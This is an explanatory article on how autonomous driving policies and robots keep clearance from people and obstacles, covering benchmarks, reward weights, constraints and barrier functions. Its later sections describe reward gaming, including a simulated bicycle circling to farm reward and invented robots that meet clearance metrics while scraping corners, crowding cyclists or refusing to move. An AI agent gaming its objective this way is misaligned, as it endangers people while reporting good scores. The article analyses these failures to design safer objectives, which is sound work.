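An agent may pass a person with wide clearance for reasons unrelated to that person. Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested this by erasing pedestrians from camera pictures of real drives. They gave six driving policies each picture with and without the pedestrian, then compared the planned paths. They used 246 scenes from Singapore, at the recorded speed and at 4 and 8 m/s.

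In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of her, so restoring her to the picture should have changed the plan. Yang and colleagues counted a response as avoidance if the plan moved by at least half a metre on average and its average clearance increased by at least half a metre. Only 15 plans (1.9%) met both conditions. The median change in clearance was between 0 and 3 centimetres, depending on the policy.

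They also darkened the pictures to imitate night. Three of the six policies then planned to drive faster, and their paths passed 24 to 47 centimetres closer to the pedestrian on average. For all six, darkening the picture moved the plan further than erasing the pedestrian did.

The cars never drove these plans, and a real car would plan again as it got closer. The editing was also imperfect: a separate detector still found the pedestrian in 8.5% of the pictures edited to remove her. But on another set of real scenes, the recorded human drives were much safer than the plans made without the pedestrian, while letting the policies see her improved their plans only slightly. The test doesn't show whether a policy ignores her because of its objective, its training data or its vision.

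### Reporting clearance beside the task score

A *held-out measure* is a safety measure that developers use to judge an agent but not to train or tune it. If clearance is held out, a team can check whether the agent improved its task score by passing closer to obstacles. Clearance is no longer held out if designers use the trial-and-error method in Knox and colleagues' survey to adjust the reward until the clearance figure looks good. They then need new routes or obstacles for a fair test.

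*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) measured clearance alongside the official score of nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Chang and Ahmed modified PDM-Closed, a planner that generates 15 possible paths and picks the one with the best combination of collision penalties, time-to-collision, progress and comfort. Their version kept the planner's chosen path unless that path's predicted safety margin was negative. In that case, it took the best-scoring alternative with a margin of at least zero, if there was one.

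In one scene with a pedestrian, the modified planner raised the clearance at one moment from 0.73 to 1.12 metres, but the official score for the scenario stayed the same. This shows that the score can fail to reflect a 39-centimetre difference in clearance. Chang and Ahmed chose the scene as an illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how often such gains occur.

Over all 50 scenarios, the differences were small:

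| Measure | Original planner | Modified planner |
|---|---|---|
| Official score | 0.944 | 0.940 |
| Average minimum clearance | 1.223 m | 1.238 m |
| Average 5th-percentile clearance | 1.603 m | 1.625 m |
| Exposure below 1 m | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| Exposure below 0.5 m | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Share of time overlapping another road user | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The confidence intervals for the clearance differences generally included zero, and Chang and Ahmed don't claim that the modified planner was safer. It had little chance to change the results, since it kept the original choice 93% of the time and never intervened in 27 of the 50 scenarios. In the last row, the original planner's car overlapped another road user almost 3% of the time while averaging 94% of the maximum score. One likely reason for the overlap is that the other road users replayed recorded movements and could drive into the car.

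### Certifying a clearance in advance

Chang and Ahmed mainly propose a way to state, before the car moves, a clearance that it will probably keep. The planner first predicts the clearance of its chosen path, using a formula whose result never exceeds the true distance between the vehicles' rectangles if the predicted movements are right. To allow for wrong predictions, they ran the planner on 150 recorded drives and calculated how far each predicted clearance exceeded the one the same formula gave for the real movements. They took the 136th smallest of these errors; just over 90% of the errors were no larger than this. Subtracting it from a new prediction gives the certified clearance.

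With a single predicted future, this correction was 1.43 metres, so a predicted clearance of 2 metres became a certified clearance of 0.57 metres. Only 69% of new drives had a certified clearance of zero or more. When the planner considered many possible futures and averaged the worst tenth, the correction fell to 0.03 metres and the share rose to 87%. In 150 further drives, the true clearance was at least as large as the certified clearance in 93% of drives with the first method and 97% with the second.

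The 90% guarantee applies on average to drives like those used for the calibration, so it may not hold in every city or for every kind of encounter. It also doesn't cover the modified planner in the 50 scenarios, which didn't use the correction.

### What current benchmarks score

An evaluation score can have the same blind spot as the objective. The table compares several scores and sets of measures for driving and robot navigation:

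| Score or set of measures | Contact | Time-to-collision | Clearance to people or objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPDMS, the score of the NAVSIM driving benchmark | Yes | Yes | No |
| nuPlan's official score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures most common in CARLA research | Yes | No | No |
| Path error on nuScenes | No | No | No |
| Bae and colleagues' household robot benchmark | Yes | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues' assessment of automated vehicles | Yes | Yes | Yes |

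The CARLA row comes from *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which surveys about 100 papers that use this simulator. It lists success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and an overall driving score as the most common measures. Lane deviation and the lane-keeping check in EPDMS both capture distance from an edge, but not distance from a cyclist in the same lane.

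The nuScenes error measures how far a planned path lies from the one a human driver took. A plan half a metre closer to a pedestrian than the human's path therefore gets the same error as one half a metre further away. When Yang and colleagues erased the pedestrian from the pictures, this error changed by at most 7 centimetres for any policy.

Time-to-collision only partly accounts for clearance, since it can miss vehicles travelling close together on parallel paths. EPDMS also combines it with many other measures. Yang and colleagues attribute 95% of the spread in EPDMS scores over 783 Singapore scenes to whether the plans complied with the road map. AutoVLA ranked first of six policies over all the scenes but fifth on the 246 with a pedestrian nearby. Six policies are too few for a reliable correlation, but a company choosing a car for crowded streets would want to see the ranking for scenes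 with pedestrians.

The problem is harder to notice when the same score trains the agent and grades it. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) describes a planner trained on the components of EPDMS. With only the safety components as rewards, it scored 72.0 on EPDMS. Adding progress raised the score to 82.4, and adding comfort raised it to 85.3. As its score rose, the planner may have passed closer to people or given them more room. Either change would affect EPDMS only through something else in the score, such as collisions or time-to-collision.

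## Putting clearance into the objective, and what it costs

A designer who wants a robot to keep its distance from obstacles can either reward clearance, and let the robot trade it against a shorter path, or set a minimum clearance. The reward is easier to add to existing software, but the minimum is easier to relate to what people want.

### Rewarding each metre of clearance

Suppose that in the pillar example each metre of minimum clearance $m$ is worth $w$ metres of path. The robot then minimises

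$$L(1+m)-w\,m$$

It moves outwards until one more centimetre of clearance adds as much path as it is worth. Setting the price of clearance, $2\arcsin\frac{1+m}{5}$, equal to $w$ gives

$$m=5\sin\frac{w}{2}-1$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

| Worth of a metre of clearance, $w$ | Best clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | 0 m | 10.20 m |
| 0.5 | 0.24 m | 10.31 m |
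| 0.6 | 0.48 m | 10.44 m |
| 0.8 | 0.95 m | 10.77 m |
| 1.0 | 1.40 m | 11.17 m |
| 2.0 | 3.21 m | 13.82 m |

Doubling the weight from 0.5 to 1.0 makes the clearance almost six times as large. A designer who tried a weight of 0.3 would see no effect and might conclude that clearance terms don't work.

No single weight suits every obstacle either. At a right-angled corner, a metre of clearance adds about 1.57 metres of path, so a robot with a weight of 1.0 keeps 1.4 metres from the pillar but scrapes along the corner. Ray and colleagues similarly object to weighted penalties because nobody can check before training which weight will produce the desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

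Robots have used weighted clearance terms for decades. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996), in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, described a method that considers only speeds and turning rates from which the robot can still stop safely. *Dynamic Window Approach*, a page of software documentation, writes the score of each remaining option as

$$G(v,\omega)=\alpha\cdot\text{heading}+\beta\cdot\text{clearance}+\gamma\cdot\text{velocity}$$

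where $v$ is the speed, $\omega$ the turning rate, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The documentation describes clearance as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Fox and colleagues instead use the distance to the next obstacle on the robot's trajectory, which can be very different. A robot driving parallel to a wall at 5 centimetres has no obstacle on its trajectory, so their term wouldn't move it away from the wall. Their robot RHINO nonetheless drove safely among people at up to 95 centimetres per second. Dobrevski and Skočaj, in *Dynamic Adaptive Dynamic Window Approach*, criticise the method because its behaviour depends heavily on the weights and because it doesn't address moving obstacles.

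Current software uses several weights to control clearance. Nav2, an open-source navigation system for robots, has a controller that scores possible movements by adding up weighted penalties. By default, a collision adds a penalty of 100,000, being within 10 centimetres of an obstacle has a weight of 20, and a general preference for staying away from obstacles has a weight of 1.5. Nav2's documentation warns users not to rely on the weight of 20 to steer the robot around obstacles, because it is meant only to prevent near collisions. Any clearance beyond 10 centimetres therefore depends mostly on the weight of 1.5 and how it compares with the weights for reaching the goal and following the planned path.

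Another old method, the potential field, pushes the robot away from obstacles directly. Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, compare it with several related methods. In its simplest form, the robot keeps its intended velocity $u_0$ until its clearance $c$ falls to a chosen distance $d$:

$$u=\begin{cases}u_0+k\,n & \text{if } c\le d\\ u_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

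Here $n$ points directly away from the obstacle and $k$ is the strength of the push. If the robot is driving straight at the pillar at 1 m/s and $k$ is 0.5 m/s, it slows to 0.5 m/s but still hits the pillar. If $k$ is 1.5 m/s, the push drives it backwards until it is outside the distance $d$, where it heads towards the pillar again, so it never hits the pillar or gets round it.

### Why reward shaping cannot create a margin

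Designers often guide a learning agent towards good behaviour with small extra rewards, a method called reward shaping, but this can go wrong. In a 1998 experiment quoted in Klassen's lecture slides (2016), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle by rewarding it for driving towards its goal, without punishing it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, since it earned points whenever it headed towards the goal and lost none when it turned away.

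A reward for moving away from obstacles would have the same flaw. If a robot gained a point for every metre it moved away from the pillar and lost nothing for approaching, it could earn points forever by driving back and forth. Subtracting a point for every metre of approach would prevent this, but the reward would then have no effect on the robot's path. In the pillar example, the robot starts and finishes 4 metres from the pillar. If its minimum clearance is $m$, it loses $4-m$ points on the way in and regains them on the way out, so its total is zero whether it touches the pillar or stays a metre away.

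Ng, Harada and Russell proved a general version of this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Let $\Phi(s)$ be any score for a state, such as the clearance there, and let the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ be

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, everything between the first and last states cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

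If the final state has a score of zero, the total depends only on where the agent started, which it can't change. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. A clearance reward of this form can speed up training, and it may affect an agent that stops learning early, but it can't make a wider path optimal if one closer to the obstacles was optimal before. *Reward Shaping*, an online chapter, credits Devlin and Kudenko with extending the theorem to scores that change over time, so varying the score during the run doesn't change this result.

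Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward of another form can change the best policy in some environments. They wanted to avoid such changes, but a designer who wants a margin needs the best policy to change. Hao's proximity penalty works because the arm loses reward for every step it spends near a pillar and does not get it back when it leaves.

### The smallest penalty that makes avoidance optimal

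Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty for entering an unsafe state that makes the best policy as safe as the environment allows. They propose giving unsafe states a reward just below

$$\bar R=\min\left\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. $D$ is the longest time that a run can be expected to last, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely.

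In the simplest example, an agent can reach an unsafe state in one step or its goal in two, and it loses a point with every step. With no extra penalty, it goes to the unsafe state because it loses one point instead of two. $D$ is 2 and $C$ is 1, so $\bar R$ is −2, and the agent prefers the goal if it loses more than 2 points for entering the unsafe state.

Now suppose that each first action has the other's effect a quarter of the time, and that the step into the goal also fails a quarter of the time. $C$ falls to 0.5, and the formula gives a penalty of −4. Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that no smaller penalty would make the agent safe, but in this example any penalty above 2.33 points is enough, because the safe route loses 2.33 points on average. Taken literally, the formula also gives no answer if two different policies are equally safe from every state, as with the two ways round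 the pillar, because $C$ is then zero.

Their software estimates the penalty without calculating $D$ or $C$. While the agent learns, the software tracks the highest and lowest total rewards the agent has come to expect in any state, and uses the gap between them as the penalty. They tested this on a grid with a patch of lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves went in a random direction. Fixed penalties that were too small produced policies that ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when the moves became less reliable.

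A penalty for entering unsafe states creates clearance only if the designer counts being too close as unsafe. Suppose the robot mustn't touch the pillar and receives a one-off penalty for coming within half a metre of it. Entering that zone shortens the path by at most 25 centimetres, so any penalty that outweighs this saving keeps the robot out. But if the robot has to enter the zone anyway, for example to get through a narrow passage, the penalty has already been applied and gives it no further reason to stay away from the pillar's surface.

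### Limits on expected cost

Ray and colleagues recommend separating the task from the safety requirement. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent looks for the highest reward among policies whose expected cost stays within a limit $d$ that the designer sets:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]\le d$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, for example 1 if the robot touches something and 0 otherwise. The Lagrangian method, a common way to solve this, multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts it from the reward. The designer chooses the limit, and the software adjusts the weight during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it while the agent stays below.

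Under a limit on expected collisions, the clearance a robot needs shrinks as its steering becomes more accurate. If the limit is one collision in 1,000 passes, reducing the steering error from 10 centimetres to 1 reduces the margin needed from 31 centimetres to 3. To keep the robot half a metre from people, the designer has to base the limit on distance, for example by capping the expected number of steps the robot spends within half a metre of anyone.

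Even then, the limit applies on average. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that such methods can satisfy a constraint in expectation without keeping every state safe. If the limit is an average of two steps per run spent too close to people, a robot could meet it by keeping its distance in nine runs and spending 20 steps 5 centimetres from somebody in the tenth.

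Ray and colleagues tested several algorithms in 18 simulated environments. The table gives their results relative to PPO, which ignored the costs:

| Algorithm | Task reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with the Lagrangian method | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.78 | 0.59 |

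The two algorithms that came close to meeting the limit earned a third or less of the unconstrained reward. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because driving through hazards is often quicker, but the results don't show how much a better algorithm could recover. Constrained policy optimisation kept most of the reward largely by breaking the limit.

### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* enforces a minimum clearance at every moment instead of on average. Let $h=c-d$ be the clearance beyond the required distance $d$. The controller follows the robot's intended command as closely as it can while ensuring that

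$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $d$ at 0.5 metres and $\alpha$ at 1 per second, a robot 2.5 metres from a wall may approach it at up to 2 m/s. At 1 metre it may approach at 0.5 m/s, and at half a metre it may not approach at all. The rule doesn't restrict movement along the wall.

If the robot starts with enough clearance and always obeys the rule, it never comes closer than $d$. Unlike a penalty, this guarantee holds however much the robot would gain by cutting the corner, but the robot must be able to brake hard enough to obey. A robot moving as fast as the rule allows must brake at $\alpha v$, so with $\alpha$ at 1 a robot moving at 2 m/s needs exactly the 2 m/s² that its brakes can deliver. If a designer sets $\alpha$ at 4 to let the robot move faster near obstacles, the rule allows 2 m/s when the clearance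 is half a metre more than $d$, and then requires braking at 8 m/s². Wei and Liu's framework avoids this problem in theory by assuming that commands have no upper limit.

Zhao and colleagues therefore treat some positions as unsafe at high speed even if the robot isn't yet too close. For a robot heading straight at a wall, one can subtract the braking distance:

$$h=c-d-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 2 m/s, with braking $b$ of 2 m/s², the robot must now start braking 1.5 metres from the wall, or earlier if it reacts slowly. Zhao and colleagues use a more general rule that also covers turning and moving obstacles, and it needs only a simulator that predicts the robot's next state. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments, their safeguard had no violations during training and got about 95% of the reward of leading safe-learning methods. Their proof assumes that the simulator is right and that the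 robot can always produce any relative acceleration and turning rate within known bounds. The second assumption fails if somebody runs at a robot backed into a corner.

Methods also differ in when they intervene. Wei and Liu compare barrier functions with the *safe set algorithm*, which leaves the robot alone until it reaches the limit and then forces it to retreat. In their simulations, the safe set algorithm intervened less often than the barrier function but more sharply. A combined version, which waits until the limit and then applies the barrier function's gentler correction, did best on most of their tests. A sharp correction half a metre from somebody is also likely to startle them.

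Computers issue commands at intervals, so a robot could obey the rule at each step and hit something in between. Liu, Huang and Belta (2025), in *Learning Safety for Obstacle Avoidance via Control Barrier Functions*, address this for robots of irregular shape. If the clearance is 30 centimetres and no point on the robot's surface moves more than 30 centimetres before the next step, the robot can't reach a stationary obstacle. But they estimate the clearance with a neural network, which has no guaranteed limit on its error. If the network estimates 30 centimetres when the true clearance is 25, the robot could still hit the obstacle. They also note that there may be no command that satisfies both the safety rule and the limits on the robot's movements.

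The guarantee covers only the objects and shapes that the software represents. In *WBAG*, Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) put a barrier function between a robot arm and the AI model that controls it. Earlier filters of this kind typically protected a simplified shape around the gripper, so an elbow or a carried object could still knock something over. Their filter protects the whole arm and any object it has picked up. The proof doesn't cover the moment of grasping, because the object may already be too close to something else when it starts counting as part of the robot.

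In simulated tests, 97.4% of runs met the safety standard for surrounding objects, but only 59.4% were both safe and successful. In about 38% of runs, the arm was safe but didn't finish its task. The filter may not have caused all of these failures, since AI models that control robot arms often fail without one.

### Longer paths and blocked passages

Half a metre of clearance at the pillar adds 25 centimetres to the path, and Hao's proximity penalty lengthened the arm's path by 19%. These detours are short because there was room to go round. In a narrow passage, a fixed minimum clearance can add far more distance. A robot 0.6 metres wide that must keep 0.5 metres clear on each side needs a gap of 1.6 metres. It can't use a gap of 1.2 metres, although it would fit through the middle with 30 centimetres on either side. If the only other route is 40 metres longer, the robot has to drive the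 extra 40 metres for the sake of 20 centimetres more clearance on each side. If there is no other route, it can't make its delivery.

A weighted reward avoids this, since a robot with $w$ at 1.0 would give up 20 centimetres of clearance to shorten its path by more than 20 centimetres. But it would make the same trade whether the gap was between two walls or between a wall and a child.

Al-Jumaily and Leung stopped their indoor robot from cutting corners by thickening the walls on its map. The robot was 33 centimetres wide and 44 long, but they treated it as a disc 55 centimetres across so that it would always have room to turn on the spot. They then added a safety distance of 7 centimetres on each side, which they chose by experiment, so the robot needed a gap of 69 centimetres, about twice its actual width. The paths were safer but no longer the shortest, and the thicker walls closed off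 some gaps that the robot could have driven straight through.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

People can block a robot's way even if there is plenty of room, because the robot doesn't know where they will go. Suppose somebody is walking towards a robot down the middle of a corridor 5 metres wide. Each has a radius of 0.3 metres, and the robot must keep half a metre of clearance. The robot's prediction of her sideways position has a standard deviation that grows by 0.3 metres for every second it looks ahead. To keep its distance with 95% probability on either side, the robot's centre must stay at least

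$$0.3+0.3+0.5+1.96\times0.3\,t$$

metres from the middle of the corridor when they meet $t$ seconds from now. The wall limits it to 2.2 metres. If they will meet in more than about 1.9 seconds, the robot finds no acceptable path and stops, although it could pass with 1.6 metres to spare if she kept walking straight.

With one pedestrian, waiting solves the problem, because the prediction becomes more precise as she gets closer. In a steady crowd, someone else is always a few seconds away, so the robot may never move. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*. Dropping the half-metre requirement would extend the horizon from 1.9 to 2.7 seconds, but the growing uncertainty would still block the corridor.

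Better predictions help more, especially if they account for people making room. A robot that expects an oncoming pedestrian to step aside slightly can keep moving, as people do. But it may come to rely on pedestrians to do most of the avoiding. Its clearance record would then look good because pedestrians moved out of its way, which is the problem Probst and colleagues warn about.

### When the robot optimises clearance itself

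Once clearance is part of the objective, the robot may find ways to raise it without making anyone safer. The bicycle that circled its starting point is a documented case of this kind of failure, but it involved distance to a goal instead of clearance. Hao's experiments are a closer example, since some of the arms with a doubled clearance term never learned to reach the goal. The three cases below are invented.

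In the first, a company requires an average minimum clearance of half a metre, and its robot passes the pillar and a right-angled corner equally often. Clearance adds much less path at the pillar than at the corner, so the shortest way to meet the requirement is to keep 1 metre from the pillar and none from the corner. This saves about 40 centimetres for each pair of obstacles compared with keeping half a metre from both, but the robot scrapes along every corner.

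Suppose a robot's reward counts distance from pedestrians but leaves out cyclists. The robot is 0.6 metres wide and passes between a pedestrian and a cyclist who are 3 metres apart. Driving down the middle leaves 1.2 metres on each side. Moving towards the cyclist raises the measured clearance to 2.3 metres but leaves the cyclist only 10 centimetres. Similarly, a car rewarded only for its distance from the car in front could brake hard whenever it gets close, which endangers the driver behind.

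In the third, the robot doesn't set off. It starts 4 metres from the pillar, so if each metre of minimum clearance is worth 2 metres of path, staying put scores 8. The best route past the pillar scores 6.4 for clearance and loses 13.8 for distance, a net score of −7.4. The robot therefore goes only if arriving is worth more than 15.4 metres of path, compared with 10.2 if clearance had no value.

### Caps, separate limits and held-out measures

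Capping the reward for clearance at a sufficient distance solves several of these problems. If the reward stops rising at half a metre, any weight above 0.61 makes the robot keep exactly half a metre from the pillar. A weight of 2 does the same at the right-angled corner, so the designer no longer has to find a precise value. Staying parked also becomes less attractive, because it gets no more reward for clearance than a careful trip, and arriving needs to be worth only 10.45 metres of path. If the company caps each run's clearance before averaging, a metre of clearance at the pillar can't make up for touching the corner.

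Ray and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring constraints. Past a certain point, further improvement on a safety requirement usually doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. That point is hard to choose. Half a metre of clearance may be generous for a wall but too little for a toddler, and a robot that stops within 16 centimetres at 0.5 m/s may need 1.4 metres to stop at 2 m/s.

Designers can therefore set different limits for different obstacles and speeds. With 10 centimetres for walls and 50 for people, the robot can drive slowly through the 1.2-metre gap when it is empty and wait if somebody is standing in it. This removes much of the drawback of a fixed minimum, but the robot has to recognise what it is passing. If it mistakes a child for a box, it will leave only the clearance set for a box, so it is safer to treat anything unfamiliar as a person. The limits also have to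 affect how the robot moves, and they often didn't in Bae and colleagues' tests.

Using several measures makes gaming harder if each has its own pass mark. Separate minimums for the pillar and the corner would reveal a robot that trades one for the other, and an arrival rate would reveal one that never leaves. If the designer adds the measures into one score, a good result on one can again make up for a bad result on another, and the weights matter as much as before.

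Held-out measures can catch some of the remaining problems. For a robot trained on distance from pedestrians, these could include its distance from cyclists, how often people change course to avoid it, and how hard the cars behind it have to brake. But they can only detect problems that somebody has thought to look for. The robot that leaves a cyclist 10 centimetres of clearance would pass every test on pedestrians, and a team that didn't think of cyclists when writing the reward may not think of them when designing the tests.
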